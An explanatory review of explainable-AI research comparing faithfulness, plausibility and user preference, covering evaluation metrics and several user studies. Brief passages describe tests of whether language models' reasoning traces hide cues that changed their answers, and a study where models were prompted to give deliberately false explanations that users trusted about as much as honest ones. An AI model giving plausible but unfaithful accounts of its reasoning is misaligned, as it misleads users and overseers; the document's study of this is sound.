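# Do people prefer the explanations that are faithful to the model?

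## What preference, usefulness and faithfulness measure

An explanation method produces an account of why an AI model gave a particular output. People want such methods because the most accurate models, especially large neural networks, run on millions of numerical parameters that nobody can read as reasons. A doctor may want to know which symptoms led a model to predict flu, while a developer may want to know whether the model relies on something irrelevant, such as the patient's ID number.

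Asking people which of two explanations they prefer measures stated preference, and asking how much an explanation helped them measures perceived usefulness. To measure demonstrated usefulness, researchers give people a task and see whether they do it better with the explanation than without it. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what drove the model's output, and measuring it requires comparing the explanation with the model itself. Some papers call this property fidelity or correctness.

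Researchers have reported preference, usefulness and faithfulness all as the "quality" of an explanation, and the three are easy to confuse. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, supported their method with a mathematical uniqueness proof and user studies showing a better match to human intuition. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, listed that paper among several that do not clearly distinguish between convincing people and describing the model.

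### Kinds of explanation

Most of the experiments on this question use feature attributions, which score each part of the input (a word, a pixel, a moment in a signal) by its importance to the output. A saliency map is a feature attribution drawn as a heatmap. Two attribution methods turn up again and again:

- **LIME**, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced, switches off random parts of the input, records the model's output for each altered copy, and fits a simple weighted sum to the results. Copies close to the original count most. The weights in the sum are the explanation.
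- **SHAP**, Lundberg and Lee's method, starts from the model's average output, reveals the input's features one at a time, and notes how far each one moves the expected output. It then averages over every possible order of revealing them.

Explanations can also be rules ("if the patient has a fever and a cough, answer flu"), and a complete list of rules can make predictions on its own. Example-based explanations show training cases that the model represents similarly to the current one, and prototypes show a typical case of each class. A counterfactual explanation gives a change to the input that would have changed the output. For example, the model would have approved the loan if the applicant's income had been higher.

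Language models also give explanations in prose. A self-explanation is the model's account of its own answer. A reasoning trace, or chain of thought, is the step-by-step text the model writes before answering. Sun (2026) points out in the doctoral thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* that researchers introduced reasoning traces mainly to make answers more accurate. Reading them as explanations is a second use.

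### Faithfulness and plausibility

Jacovi and Goldberg define plausibility as "how convincing the interpretation is to humans" and faithfulness as how accurately it reflects the model's true reasoning process. Either can occur without the other. *Towards Faithful Model Explanation in NLP* (Lyu, Apidianaki and Callison-Burch, 2024) gives an extreme example of each. A printout of every weight in the model would be perfectly faithful but convince nobody. If people were asked which features they themselves would use, and then given their own answer as the explanation of the model, that explanation would be perfectly plausible but have nothing to do with the model.

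Explanations are dangerous when they have high plausibility but low faithfulness. In Jacovi and Goldberg's example, a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with a sensible-looking explanation, and mistakes the explanation for the actual basis of the prediction.

An experiment by Ribeiro and colleagues shows the difference. They trained a classifier to tell wolves from huskies, using 20 photos in which every wolf stood on snow and no husky did. The classifier then predicted "wolf" for any of 60 new photos that had snow or a light background at the bottom, whatever the animal looked like.

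Here is a toy version with numbers. Suppose that a classifier computes

score = 3·snow + 1·snout

where snow is 1 if the photo contains snow and snout is 1 if the animal has a wolf's snout; otherwise each is 0. The classifier answers "wolf" if the score is above 2 and "husky" if not. A photo of a wolf on snow scores 4, so the answer is "wolf". Explanation A highlights the snout. Explanation B highlights the snow.

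Explanation A is more plausible, because a person who wanted to show that an animal is a wolf would point at the animal. Explanation B is more faithful, which anyone can see in this case by reading the formula.

### Testing an explanation against the model

A trained neural network comes with no such formula. Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues point out in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics* (2019) that validating a measure of faithfulness would require the true saliency map, which is what the explanation methods are trying to estimate. Networks also combine features in non-linear ways, so it is hard to isolate one pixel's share of the output. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot grade the explanations for faithfulness instead, because anyone who understood the model well enough to do so would not need the explanation.

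In special cases, researchers can know which features a model uses and check an explanation against them. They can do this by explaining a model that is simple enough to read. Ribeiro and colleagues trained logistic regressions and decision trees that used at most ten features per input, and LIME recovered more than 90% of those features. Researchers can also plant a feature in the data. Lyu and colleagues describe doing this with movie reviews by assigning the labels at random, then changing every article to "the" in reviews labeled positive and to "a" in the rest. Any model that beats chance must be using the articles, so a faithful attribution should highlight them. The score is the overlap between the highlighted words and the planted articles.

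However, the planted feature has to be the only usable cue. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) warn in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* that high accuracy does not guarantee that a model relies on the feature the experimenter intended. Success on an artificial task also does not prove that a method will be faithful on a natural one.

For ordinary models the usual approach is deletion. The tester removes what the explanation marks as important and watches how far the output falls. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark of seven text datasets, define two such measures. Let p(x) be the probability that the model gives to its original answer on input x, and let r be the words that the explanation highlights. Then

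comprehensiveness = p(x) − p(x without r)

sufficiency = p(x) − p(r alone)

High comprehensiveness is good because removing the important words should make the model less confident in its answer, while low sufficiency is good because the highlighted words alone should preserve the answer. When a method scores every word instead of selecting a few, DeYoung and colleagues average the result over several cut-offs, from the top 1% of words to the top 50%.

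B is more faithful than A on both measures when they are applied to the toy classifier, with its score in place of a probability. Deleting the snout lowers the score from 4 to 3, so A has a comprehensiveness of 1. Deleting the snow lowers it from 4 to 1, so B has a comprehensiveness of 3, and the answer changes to "husky". Keeping only the snout leaves a score of 1, so A has a sufficiency of 3. Keeping only the snow leaves a score of 3, so B has a sufficiency of 1.

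SHAP values would also match B. Lundberg and Lee show that, for a weighted sum of features that vary independently, a feature's SHAP value is its weight times the difference between its value and its average. If half of all photos contain snow and half contain a wolf's snout, the snow's SHAP value is 3 × (1 − 0.5) = 1.5 and the snout's is 0.5.

ERASER also contains passages that human annotators marked as the evidence for each label. DeYoung and colleagues use agreement with those passages as a measure of plausibility, so plausibility and faithfulness can be compared on the same explanations. On movie reviews, attention weights, which a network uses to mix information from different words, agreed with the annotators better than LIME did (0.417 against 0.280, where 1 is perfect), but LIME had the higher comprehensiveness (0.187 against 0.129). LIME had the higher comprehensiveness on all seven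 datasets, though on two of them the gap was under 0.02. Attention agreed better with the annotators on five of the seven, so an evaluator who went by human agreement alone would have chosen the less comprehensive method on those five.

Deletion cannot be used on a self-explanation, because the explanation is not part of the input, so testers use counterfactual tests instead. In the version that Sun describes, the tester inserts a word into the input, and if the model's answer changes, a faithful explanation should mention the word. Similarly, if adding snow to a photo of a husky makes the toy classifier switch to "wolf", an explanation that discusses only the ears fails the test. For reasoning traces, the tester often inserts a cue, such as a hint that the user favours a particular answer, and checks whether the trace acknowledges the cue when it has changed the answer. Other tests alter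 the trace itself to see whether the final answer changes with it. Sun cites critics who object that such tests show only whether a model's outputs are consistent with each other, since different internal computations could have produced the answer and the explanation.

### When the tests disagree

All of these tests are imperfect. Deleting words can leave an ungrammatical text unlike anything in the training data, and the model's confidence may fall just because the text is strange. Lyu and colleagues cite an experiment in which image classifiers still reached decent accuracy when they were retrained on inputs with 90% of the features removed. Much of the drop in performance in an ordinary deletion test may therefore come from the strangeness of the altered input. Retraining avoids this problem, but it produces a different model from the one that needed explaining.

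The tests also measure different things. In the toy classifier, the snout adds 1 to the score but never changes the answer, because snow is enough for "wolf" without the snout, and the snout is not enough without snow. An explanation that gives the snout a quarter of the credit is therefore right about the score but wrong about the answer. Whether it is faithful depends on whether "what drove the output" refers to the score or the answer, which the definition of faithfulness does not specify. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) rebuilds eight measures in a common form and concludes more generally that "faithfulness" names an incompletely specified relation, so anyone who measures it has to make some substantive choices first.

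The disagreements are large in practice. Tomsett and colleagues scored saliency maps for a small image classifier by deleting the most relevant pixels first, and then by deleting the least relevant first. The two procedures produced opposite rankings, though they should favour the same methods. In the second, an edge detector, which doesn't use the model, scored among the best. Tomsett and colleagues tested one model on one dataset, and they offer the result as proof that such measures can fail, not that they always do.

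Recent studies also found disagreement between measures. *DocXEval* (2026), an evaluation of explanations for models that process documents, found moderate correlations among some faithfulness measures, but two correlated with none of the others. In *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (2026), two tests of written explanations gave opposite results on 48% of cases from a set of commonsense questions, averaged over four models, which is about as often as two coin tosses would differ.

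The tests have something in common, but not enough for one to replace another. *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization* (2026) covers two families of tests for reasoning traces. One family intervenes on the text of the trace, and the other makes the model unlearn the content of a reasoning step and checks whether the answer changes. Training models to do better on the first kind also improved their results on the second in 40 of 48 settings. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) recommends using several different measures and reporting where they conflict. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that faithfulness should be a matter of degree, because any explanation simpler than the model leaves something out and would fail a strict pass/fail test.

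### Asking people

Researchers commonly collect preferences in four ways. On a rating scale, a person gives each explanation a number, say from 1 to 7, for how clear or convincing it is. In a forced choice, the person sees two explanations and picks one. In a ranking, the person puts several explanations in order. A satisfaction questionnaire combines answers to a series of statements into one score. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 97 user studies, in which the Explanation Satisfaction Scale is a standard questionnaire of this kind.

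Ratings can show that a person finds every explanation poor, which a forced choice hides. A forced choice reveals small differences that ratings can blur because people have different ideas of what a "5" means, but it also makes people choose even when they have no preference.

The subject of the question matters at least as much. Ribeiro and colleagues showed 27 graduate students, all with some training in machine learning, ten predictions from their wolf classifier and asked whether they would trust it. Ten students said yes before seeing LIME's explanations, and three said yes afterwards. The explanations had exposed a bad model, as they should, but an evaluator who scored explanations by the trust they create would have given them a low score.

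A person who compares A with B usually sees a photo, a label and a highlighted patch, none of which shows what the classifier computed. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore argue that human judgments of explanations measure plausibility and should not be used to test faithfulness. Their argument is strongest for people who see a single output. People who have seen a model make several predictions have some evidence about it. After seeing ten predictions and no explanations, 12 of the 27 students had already mentioned the snow as a possible factor.

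### Testing what people can do

Measuring demonstrated usefulness requires a task with a right answer. In forward simulation, people predict what the model will output on a new input. In counterfactual simulation, they are given an input and the model's output, and predict what the model would output after a specific edit to the input, such as replacing snow with grass. Success at either task is called simulatability. The correct prediction is always the model's answer, even when that answer is wrong. People's performance is usually compared with that of people who predict without an explanation.

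Suppose one reader has seen only explanation A and expects the toy classifier to rely on the snout, while another has seen only explanation B and expects it to rely on the snow.

| New photo | Score | Classifier's answer | Reader of A predicts | Reader of B predicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wolf on snow | 4 | wolf | wolf | wolf |
| Husky on grass | 0 | husky | husky | husky |
| Wolf on grass | 1 | husky | wolf | husky |
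| Husky on snow | 3 | wolf | husky | wolf |

The reader of A gets the last two photos wrong, while the reader of B gets everything right. Both readers score the same on the first two rows, where the photos resemble the training photos, with wolves on snow and huskies off it. An experiment that used only photos like these would find no difference between the explanations. A simulation test can detect this difference only if it includes cases where the plausible reason and the real one lead to different answers.

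Simulation has other weaknesses. Lyu and colleagues note that people find it hard to set aside their own view of the correct label. When they predict the model's output wrongly, the explanation may be unfaithful, or they may not have understood it. They can also predict correctly without learning anything about the model, as when the explanation for each new input is "because this is a wolf". One remedy is to show people explanations during a training phase and withhold them during the test.

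Decision accuracy measures how often people make the right decision themselves after seeing the model's recommendation, with or without an explanation. Experimenters sometimes also record how long people take. This measure is the closest to what most users want from an explanation, but it is further from faithfulness than simulation is. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the model when the highlights look sensible, and their decisions would improve, but they would learn nothing from the highlights about which words the model had used.

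Perceived usefulness can also differ from demonstrated usefulness. Across the studies that Rong and colleagues reviewed, explanations made people feel they understood a model better, but had mixed effects on how well they understood it when tested.

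## Preferences that change with the scenario and the way of asking

If a study finds no consistent preference between two kinds of explanation, people may be indifferent, or they may have firm preferences that differ from person to person. Or the same person may prefer one kind for one prediction and the other kind for the next, or give a different answer when the question changes.

These situations are easy to mix up because they can produce the same average. Suppose ten people compare explanations A and B for two predictions, using a scale from 1 (strongly prefer A) to 5 (strongly prefer B), with 3 for no preference.

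| Group | First prediction | Second prediction | Average of all 20 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent | ten 3s | ten 3s | 3 |
| Divided | five 1s and five 5s | the same five 1s and five 5s | 3 |
| Dependent on the case | ten 1s | ten 5s | 3 |

The average and median are 3 in every row. A test of whether the answers lean to one side also detects no lean in the divided group, because the two camps' answers offset each other. Only the spread of the answers distinguishes a divided group from an indifferent one, and a reversal shows up only if the analyst looks at each prediction separately.

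If users are indifferent, a developer can give them the more faithful explanation without disappointing anyone. If they are evenly divided, either choice will disappoint half of them. If their preference depends on the case, the developer has to find out which features of the case affect it.

### Preferences that depend on the case

Winikoff (2026), in *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents*, found both divided and reversed preferences in one experiment. A BDI (belief, desire and intention) agent is a program that chooses actions from explicit beliefs, goals and preferences, so software can extract the reasons for an action from the agent's plan. Winikoff compared full explanations, which answer "why did you do X?" with every relevant reason, and contrastive explanations, which answer "why did you do X instead of F?" with only the reasons that separate X from F. The alternative, F, is called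 the foil.

In Winikoff's example, an agent fetches its own staff card so that it can get coffee from a kitchen. The full explanation has six parts, including that the agent wanted kitchen coffee, that a colleague who has coffee in her office was away, and that the agent prefers kitchen coffee to coffee from a shop. If the question is why the agent took its own card instead of a colleague's, only two parts remain, that it had its own card and that it prefers to use its own.

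Software generated the full and contrastive explanations from the same plan, and each contrastive explanation was a subset of the full one. Neither kind was invented, so the choice was about how much to include.

Winikoff had 104 participants after filtering out careless and inconsistent responses. Each rated their preference between the two explanations in six scenarios, from 1 (strongly prefer full) to 5 (strongly prefer contrastive).

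| Scenario | What the agent did | Contrastive explanation | Preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A pancake robot took ingredients from the cupboard | The ingredients are all at home | Contrastive (median 4) |
| 2 | The robot mixed the ingredients by hand | It has no mixer | Contrastive (median 4) |
| 3 | The robot flipped a pancake with a spatula | It has a spatula | Full (median 2) |
| 4 | A rescue drone with a low battery headed for a charging station | It was not at the station | Full (median 2) |
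| 5 | The drone gave supplies to a first responder | It is with the responder and holds undelivered supplies | Not significant |
| 6 | The drone headed for a depot to collect supplies | It has no supplies and is not at the depot | Not significant |

The preferences in the first four scenarios are unlikely to be due to chance. Each p-value is below 0.004, which is low enough even after correcting for six tests. The same people answered all six questions, so some of them must have answered differently in scenarios 3 and 4 than in scenarios 1 and 2.

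In Scenario 6, however, the test for a lean to one side gave p = 0.81. That result alone suggests indifference, but the distribution of answers had two peaks, so the group was divided, as in the example above.

Winikoff suggests that people dislike a contrastive explanation when they did not have its foil in mind. In scenario 3 the foil was tossing the pancake into the air, so the contrastive explanation mentioned only the spatula. Someone who wondered why the robot flipped the pancake at that moment would want to know that the first side was ready, and only the full explanation included that. The same reasoning fits scenario 4, where the contrastive explanation left out the low battery. Winikoff proposes letting users specify the foil.

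Some people may also have chosen the contrastive explanations just because they were shorter. In scenarios 5 and 6, the full explanation may have put some people off because it mentioned a task of guiding the responder, although the scenario described a delivery.

Before making these comparisons, the participants had gone through the scenarios in three groups, which saw full explanations, contrastive explanations or none. The two groups that saw explanations rated the quality of them, and the ratings did not differ significantly between the groups in any scenario. These tests were less sensitive because only about 70 people rated explanations. Still, in scenario 3, where people later clearly preferred the full explanation, the test of the ratings gave a p-value of 1.0.

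Trust did not match preference either. People who had seen contrastive explanations trusted both systems more than people who had seen full ones, by about half a point on a five-point scale. In scenarios 3 and 4, the two in which people preferred the full explanation, those who had seen it were less confident that the agent had acted correctly than those who had seen no explanation.

Ramon, Vermeire and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Consumer Preferences for Explanations Generated by XAI Algorithms*, found that preferences also change between areas of life (XAI is short for explainable AI). Their 216 participants made a series of choices between explanations of why a consumer had seen an advert, and then of why a bank had refused a consumer a loan. The explanations differed in three ways:

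- **Format.** An explanation was either a counterfactual, a ranked list of the features that led to the decision, or a ranked list that also included features that counted against it.
- **Length.** It had three features or six.
- **Specificity.** It used specific features, such as a named website, or general ones, such as "sports websites".

Ramon and colleagues used people's choices to estimate a score for each property of an explanation. A positive score means that the property made people more likely to choose an explanation, and the scores within each group of properties add up to zero. People preferred general features (0.174) to specific ones (−0.174) for adverts, but specific features (0.340) to general ones (−0.340) for loans. Format mattered for adverts, where the list of features that led to the decision scored 0.765 and the counterfactual −0.437. For refused loans, no format was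 significantly better than another.

A second study, with 960 new participants, looked only at loans and varied the outcome. After an approval, people disliked counterfactuals, which scored −0.917 for a laptop loan and −0.996 for a mortgage. After a refusal, the formats again did not differ significantly. This makes sense, because a refused applicant can use a counterfactual to work out what to change, while for a successful applicant it only describes how they could have lost the loan.

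Some preferences were stable. People chose six features over three for both adverts and loans, and the second study found the same in three of its four loan cases. The preference for specific features in loan explanations varied between people, and was stronger in those who did better on a short test of reflective thinking.

Ramon and colleagues asked participants to choose on behalf of an invented consumer, so the answers may partly reflect guesses about what other people want. The researchers also wrote the explanations to fit invented stories, so no one could have checked them against a model's actual reasons.

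Preferences also depend on whether the output surprises people. In *'That's (not) the output I expected!'*, Riveiro and Thill (2021) showed 181 people the outputs of a text classifier with either factual explanations, which gave the reasons for the output, or counterfactual ones, which gave the reasons for this output instead of another. They predicted that factual explanations would suit expected outputs and counterfactual ones would suit surprising outputs. Factual explanations did suit expected outputs, but neither kind seemed appropriate for surprising ones.

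In a follow-up, *The challenges of providing explanations of AI systems*, Riveiro and Thill (2022) asked people which explanation they would want. When the system's output matched their expectations, most people wanted no explanation, and the others wanted a factual one. When it did not match, people wanted different things. A forced choice between two explanations would have missed the preference for no explanation.

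The medium of an explanation can matter as well as its content. In *Explainable AI*, Riveiro describes an experiment on robots that decline a request. People strongly preferred a spoken explanation, but in urgent situations they wanted lights, sounds or gestures too.

Even in a single case, people may want an explanation for different purposes. *EUCA* (Jin, Fan and colleagues, 2021), a framework for designing explanations for people without technical training, gives the example of a model that predicts house prices. A seller may want to know how to raise the value of her house, while an estate agent may want to know why the model's figure differs from her own. They could rank the same two explanations in opposite orders without either being mistaken.

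### Preferences that depend on the question

Riveiro and Thill's follow-up also shows that preferences depend on how the question is asked. One group of participants picked from a list of explanation types, and another described what they wanted in their own words. For surprising outputs, the people who picked from the list agreed less with one another, while those who wrote freely leaned slightly towards a mechanistic explanation, an account of how the system works internally. *Explanations, expectations and empirical studies* (Riveiro, 2024) gives the listed options as factual, counterfactual, hybrid, other information and no explanation. There was no "mechanistic" option, so people who wanted one may have chosen different options from the list.

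In *Why Would You Suggest That?*, Sharma, Siu and colleagues (2024) found a sharper contrast by having the same people judge the same responses in two ways. They asked 99 participants to imagine being a news reporter who uses an AI assistant to write headlines. The responses came from two OpenAI models, GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4, in 11 styles. Some styles gave a headline with no explanation, or with only a remark that the model had thought carefully. Others explained the headline before or after giving it, or drew on reasoning about a related topic. For two styles, the researchers prompted the model to give a deliberately false explanation. Some styles also used earlier texts by the same author.

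Participants first rated each response on its own, saying how far they agreed that it made sense, that it helped them decide on a headline, and that they trusted the assistant. The ratings did not differ significantly between the styles on any of these questions (p = 0.86, 0.92 and 0.60). Most people somewhat or strongly agreed with every statement about every style, and the average rating was close to 4 out of 5.

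Participants then saw groups of responses side by side and ranked them by trustworthiness. This time almost every pair of styles differed significantly. In the group without the author's earlier texts, the only exception was between giving the explanation before the headline and giving it after (p = 0.53). People ranked deliberately false explanations below the ordinary ones, whether or not the model had used earlier texts.

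The consistent order in the rankings shows that people noticed differences between the responses that their ratings did not record. Ranking forces people to put responses in order, but people who saw no difference would do so more or less at random, and over 99 people the random orders would roughly cancel out. One likely reason the differences did not show up in the ratings is that most ratings were already near the top of the scale. Another is that it is easier to see what a response lacks when a better one is next to it.

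Rankings are more useful for finding out whether people can tell two styles apart. However, people usually see one response at a time, and Sharma and colleagues point out that their reactions will then be closer to the ratings. When participants saw one response at a time, they reported about as much trust in an assistant that gave a false explanation as in one that gave an ordinary explanation.

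The rankings do not show that people prefer faithful explanations, because "false" meant only that the prompt had told the model to lie. Sharma and colleagues assumed that the other explanations reflected the model's reasoning but did not measure their faithfulness, and they list this assumption as a key limitation. An ordinary explanation may also be unfaithful, and the experiment did not test whether people would notice.

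The false explanations may have ranked lower because they were less plausible. Participants cited irrelevant information as a reason to trust a response less, and a model inventing a false reason may well include some. Each style also had its own prompt, so the headlines could differ between styles, and people may partly have been ranking the headlines.

In the group without the author's earlier texts, people trusted responses with a false explanation more than responses with no explanation, which only claimed careful thought. That claim was an unlucky choice of baseline, because some participants said it made them trust the response less. In their comments, participants also disagreed about whether the lack of an explanation made a response more or less trustworthy.

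### Clear preferences and weak agreement

Other experiments have found clear preferences. Aryal and Keane (2026), in *Informative Semi-Factuals for XAI*, studied semi-factual explanations, which give a change to the input that would not have changed the output, such as "Even if you asked for $65k you would be successful." Their method adds a reason, such as the applicant's fair credit score. To find the reason, it raises the loan amount step by step and uses SHAP to track how much each feature contributes to the model's decision. As the loan amount counts more against approval, another feature's contribution grows, and the method gives that feature as the reason.

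Fifteen people each read 32 loan scenarios and chose the more useful of two explanations, one with the added reason and one without. They chose the fuller version 69% of the time for accepted loans and 80% for refused loans. In a second experiment, 15 other people compared semi-factuals that the method rated as good with ones it rated as bad, both without an added reason. They chose the good ones 69% and 81% of the time.

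These are shares of choices, and the share of people who preferred the fuller version could be quite different. If ten of the 15 people always chose the fuller explanation and the other five never did, it would get 67% of the choices. It would get about the same share if all 15 mildly preferred it and chose it two times out of three. Aryal and Keane's significance tests are based on counts of choices, so they do not distinguish between these possibilities.

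The results also don't show why people chose as they did. No version gave a wrong reason, so people may have liked having any reason at all. In the second experiment, the good semi-factuals involved larger changes than the bad ones. A customer learns more from hearing that a much larger loan would be approved than from hearing the same about a slightly larger one, regardless of how the model reached its decision.

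Rashid, Amparore and colleagues (2026), in *ShapBPT*, found that participants clearly preferred one of four kinds of saliency map. Their method, ShapBPT, estimates SHAP values for regions of an image that follow its colours and shapes. They compared it with a standard version of SHAP that divides the image into rectangles, with LIME, and with Grad-CAM, which builds a smooth heatmap from a network's internal signals. Twenty graduate students with some background in machine learning saw four images, each with four unlabelled maps, and ranked the maps for each image by how much they helped in understanding the model's prediction.

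| Method | Ranked first | Average rank (1 is best) |
|---|---|---|
| ShapBPT | 51% | 1.79 |
| Grad-CAM | 33% | 2.41 |
| LIME | 10% | 2.56 |
| SHAP with rectangles | 6% | 3.24 |

Rashid and colleagues used a Friedman test, which checks whether a set of rankings is more consistent than random orderings would be. The result was χ² = 19.56 with p = 0.0002, so the rankings were almost certainly not random. But this does not say how much the students agreed. For that, one can convert χ² into Kendall's W, which is 0 if there is no agreement and 1 if everyone gives the same order. For n rankings of k items,

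W = χ² / (n(k − 1))

There were four maps, so k = 4. The value of n could be 20 or 80, because 20 students each ranked the maps for four images, producing 80 rankings. W is 19.56 / (20 × 3) = 0.33 if n = 20 and 19.56 / (80 × 3) = 0.08 if n = 80.

Rashid and colleagues do not give the n of their test, but the average ranks allow a check. If four items have no ties, then

χ² = 0.6 × n × (sum of squared differences between each average rank and 2.5)

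The differences are −0.71, −0.09, 0.06 and 0.74, and their squares add up to about 1.06. With n = 80, χ² would be about 51, far above 19.56, so the test cannot have used the 80 rankings separately. Rashid and colleagues most likely averaged each student's ranks over the four images, then tested the 20 sets of averages. Their reported p-values for pairs of methods also fit 20 rankings much better than 80.

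So 0.33 is probably the right figure for the published test, and 0.08 comes from combining a χ² for 20 rankings with a count of 80. However, averaging over images hides any changes in a student's preference between images. The 80 separate rankings have a χ² of about 51, which gives W = 51 / (80 × 3) = 0.21.

None of these values is high. When W is 0.33 among 20 people, the average correlation between two people's rankings is only about 0.29. ShapBPT was the clear favourite overall, but students put another map first in 39 of the 80 rankings.

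A result can be significant even when agreement (W) is weak, because χ² = W × n × (k − 1) for n people ranking k items, so χ² grows with the number of people even if agreement stays the same. With four items, χ² has to exceed about 7.8 to be significant at the 5% level. A W of 0.13 is enough with 20 people, and a W of 0.013 is enough with 200, although their rankings then have almost nothing in common. A small p-value shows that some shared preference exists, but a designer who has to choose one explanation for everyone also needs to know how many people do not share it.

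The students told Rashid and colleagues that they liked ShapBPT's maps for being clear and crisp, with little noise and no blur. Anyone can see these qualities without knowing anything about the model. They also come partly from the photo itself, because ShapBPT groups pixels by colour and shape before it tests how any region affects the model's output. Tomsett and colleagues' edge detector also draws crisp outlines, without using the model.

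## Ratings of five explanation methods and users' ability to predict the model

To compare what people like with what they learn about a model, researchers need ratings and test results from the same people. *Evaluating Explainable AI* (Hase and Bansal, 2020) reports an early experiment that collected both, using five explanation methods, two datasets and the two kinds of simulation test.

### The methods and the tests

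- **LIME** listed five features with their weights, a baseline, and the total.
- **Anchor** gave a rule, such as a word whose presence makes the model very likely to repeat its prediction on similar inputs.
- **Prototype** is a classifier in its own right. It finds the stored typical case that most resembles the input and predicts that case's class. The explanation showed the typical case and up to six features that made the input resemble it.
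- **Decision Boundary** looked for a slightly edited input that the model classifies differently, then showed the edits one at a time, with the change in the model's evidence at each step.
- **Composite** showed the other four together, with only the last step from Decision Boundary.

The text data were 10,662 excerpts from film reviews, which a neural network classified as positive or negative. The tabular data were records of 15,682 people, which another network used to predict whether each person earned more than $50,000 a year. The participants were 32 trained undergraduates who had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics. Ten of them took a second test with a different method and dataset. After exclusions, Hase and Bansal had 39 tests and 2,166 responses, or about four tests for each of the ten combinations of method and dataset.

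In the forward test, students studied 16 examples of the model's predictions, then predicted its outputs on new inputs. They then studied the same 16 examples with explanations and predicted the outputs on the same new inputs again. In the counterfactual test, they predicted the model's outputs on edited inputs, first without and then with an explanation of its prediction on the original input.

Hase and Bansal made four choices to isolate the effect of the explanations:

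- **Separate test items.** Students never saw explanations of the outputs they had to predict. LIME's explanation includes the model's output, so they could otherwise have read off the answer.
- **A baseline.** The first round used the same examples without explanations, so explanations got no credit for what students had learned from the examples alone.
- **Balanced items.** In the forward test, the model was right on half of the items and wrong on the other half, so a student who just guessed the true label would score 50%. In the counterfactual test, the edit had a 50% chance of leaving the prediction unchanged.
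- **No skipping.** Students had to answer every item. Otherwise a method that helps with only a few inputs could have scored well on those few.

However, the explanations always came in the second round, and seeing the same items again might raise scores by itself. González, Rogers and Søgaard (2021) criticise this fixed order in *On the Interaction of Belief Bias and Explanations*.

### Ratings and changes in accuracy

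Students rated explanations from 1 to 7 on the question "Does this explanation show me why the system thought what it did?" Hase and Bansal told them to give high ratings to explanations that showed the reasons for a prediction, whether or not the prediction was correct. The table gives the average ratings, with standard deviations in brackets, and the changes in students' accuracy at predicting the model, in percentage points. Their average accuracy without explanations was 62.7% on the film reviews and 70.7% on the income data.

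| Method | Rating, film reviews | Change in accuracy | Rating, income data | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 4.78 (1.76) | +0.99 | 5.36 (1.70) | +11.25 |
| Anchor | 3.86 (1.79) | +1.71 | 4.99 (1.38) | +5.01 |
| Prototype | 4.45 (2.08) | +3.68 | 4.20 (1.88) | +1.68 |
| Decision Boundary | 3.85 (1.81) | −1.93 | 4.61 (1.86) | +5.27 |
| Composite | 4.47 (1.70) | +3.80 | 5.10 (1.42) | +0.33 |

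LIME's gain on the income data is the only significant change in the table (p = 0.014, 95% interval about 2 to 20 points). When Hase and Bansal split the results by type of test instead of by dataset, Prototype had a significant gain of 9.53 points on counterfactual tests (p = 0.032) but a change of −2.64 points on forward tests. They suggest that Prototype's explanations may help only when people can see them next to the input.

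Even these two gains are uncertain. Evaluating five methods on two datasets with two types of test takes 20 significance tests, which at the 5% level would produce one false positive on average even if no explanation helped.

Composite had the second-highest rating on both datasets but no definite gain on either. People may have liked an explanation that did not help them, but Composite may also have helped a good deal on the income data, where the interval for its change extends about 10 points either way. LIME was both the most popular method and the most helpful one on the income data. Across the five methods, the rank correlation between rating and gain (1 if the two orders match, 0 if they are unrelated) is 0.4 for the film reviews and 0.3 for the income data. With only five methods, neither value is statistically distinguishable from zero.

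Ratings of the same method also varied far more than the average ratings of different methods did. On the film reviews, the most and least popular methods differed by 0.93 points on average, about half the typical standard deviation of ratings for a single method.

### What the missing link rules out

Averages over five methods can't establish whether ratings predict performance, so Hase and Bansal also looked at individual answers. In the second round of the counterfactual test, students rated an explanation and predicted the model's output for an edited version of the same input, so each rating was paired with a prediction. Hase and Bansal used logistic regression to estimate how the chance of a correct prediction changes as the rating rises.

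On the film reviews (640 answers), a rise in rating from 4 to 5 was associated with a change of between −2.9 and +5.2 percentage points in the chance of a correct prediction. On the income data (515 answers), the interval was −2.6 to +5.3. Some students rate everything highly, so Hase and Bansal also measured ratings relative to each student's own average. On the film reviews, a rise of one standard deviation in this relative rating was associated with a change of between −3.9 and +12.2 points.

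All three intervals include zero, so the experiment found no evidence that ratings predict correct answers. Hase and Bansal acknowledge that this isn't evidence that ratings fail to predict them. The intervals make it unlikely that accuracy rises by much more than 5 percentage points per rating point, but ratings can differ by up to six points. At the upper end of the film-review interval, accuracy would be about 30 percentage points higher with explanations rated 7 than with explanations rated 1. At the lower end, it would be about 17 points lower.

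The experiment could easily have missed a real link. The film-review interval implies a standard error of about 2 points per step. If the true figure were 3 points per step, which would be useful, only about three in ten experiments of this size would give a statistically significant result.

The regression also compared ratings with whether students answered correctly, not with how much the explanations improved their answers. A student may rate the explanation of an obvious prediction highly and then answer correctly, but they might have done so without it. Even a strong link between ratings and correct answers would therefore not prove that people can tell which explanations help them.

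### Later tests of the link

*Perceived System Predictability* (Schuff, Adel and Vu, 2026) reports a larger test with 200 people. Participants studied a classifier's predictions on 20 restaurant reviews and then predicted its output on new ones. Afterwards, they rated six statements about how predictable the system was, such as "I can tell which responses the system will likely give." The correlation between these ratings and participants' accuracy was 0.05. The 95% interval runs from about −0.09 to 0.19, which rules out all but a weak correlation.

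Schuff and colleagues got a different result from a more complex statistical model, which allowed for curved relationships and included trust and other factors. In that model, people who found the system more predictable did better (p = 0.01), while people who trusted it more did worse. Perceived predictability and trust rise together (their correlation is 0.56), so their opposite relationships with accuracy may partly cancel out in a simple correlation. If so, ratings contain some information about performance, but an evaluator who collects only one score can't extract it.

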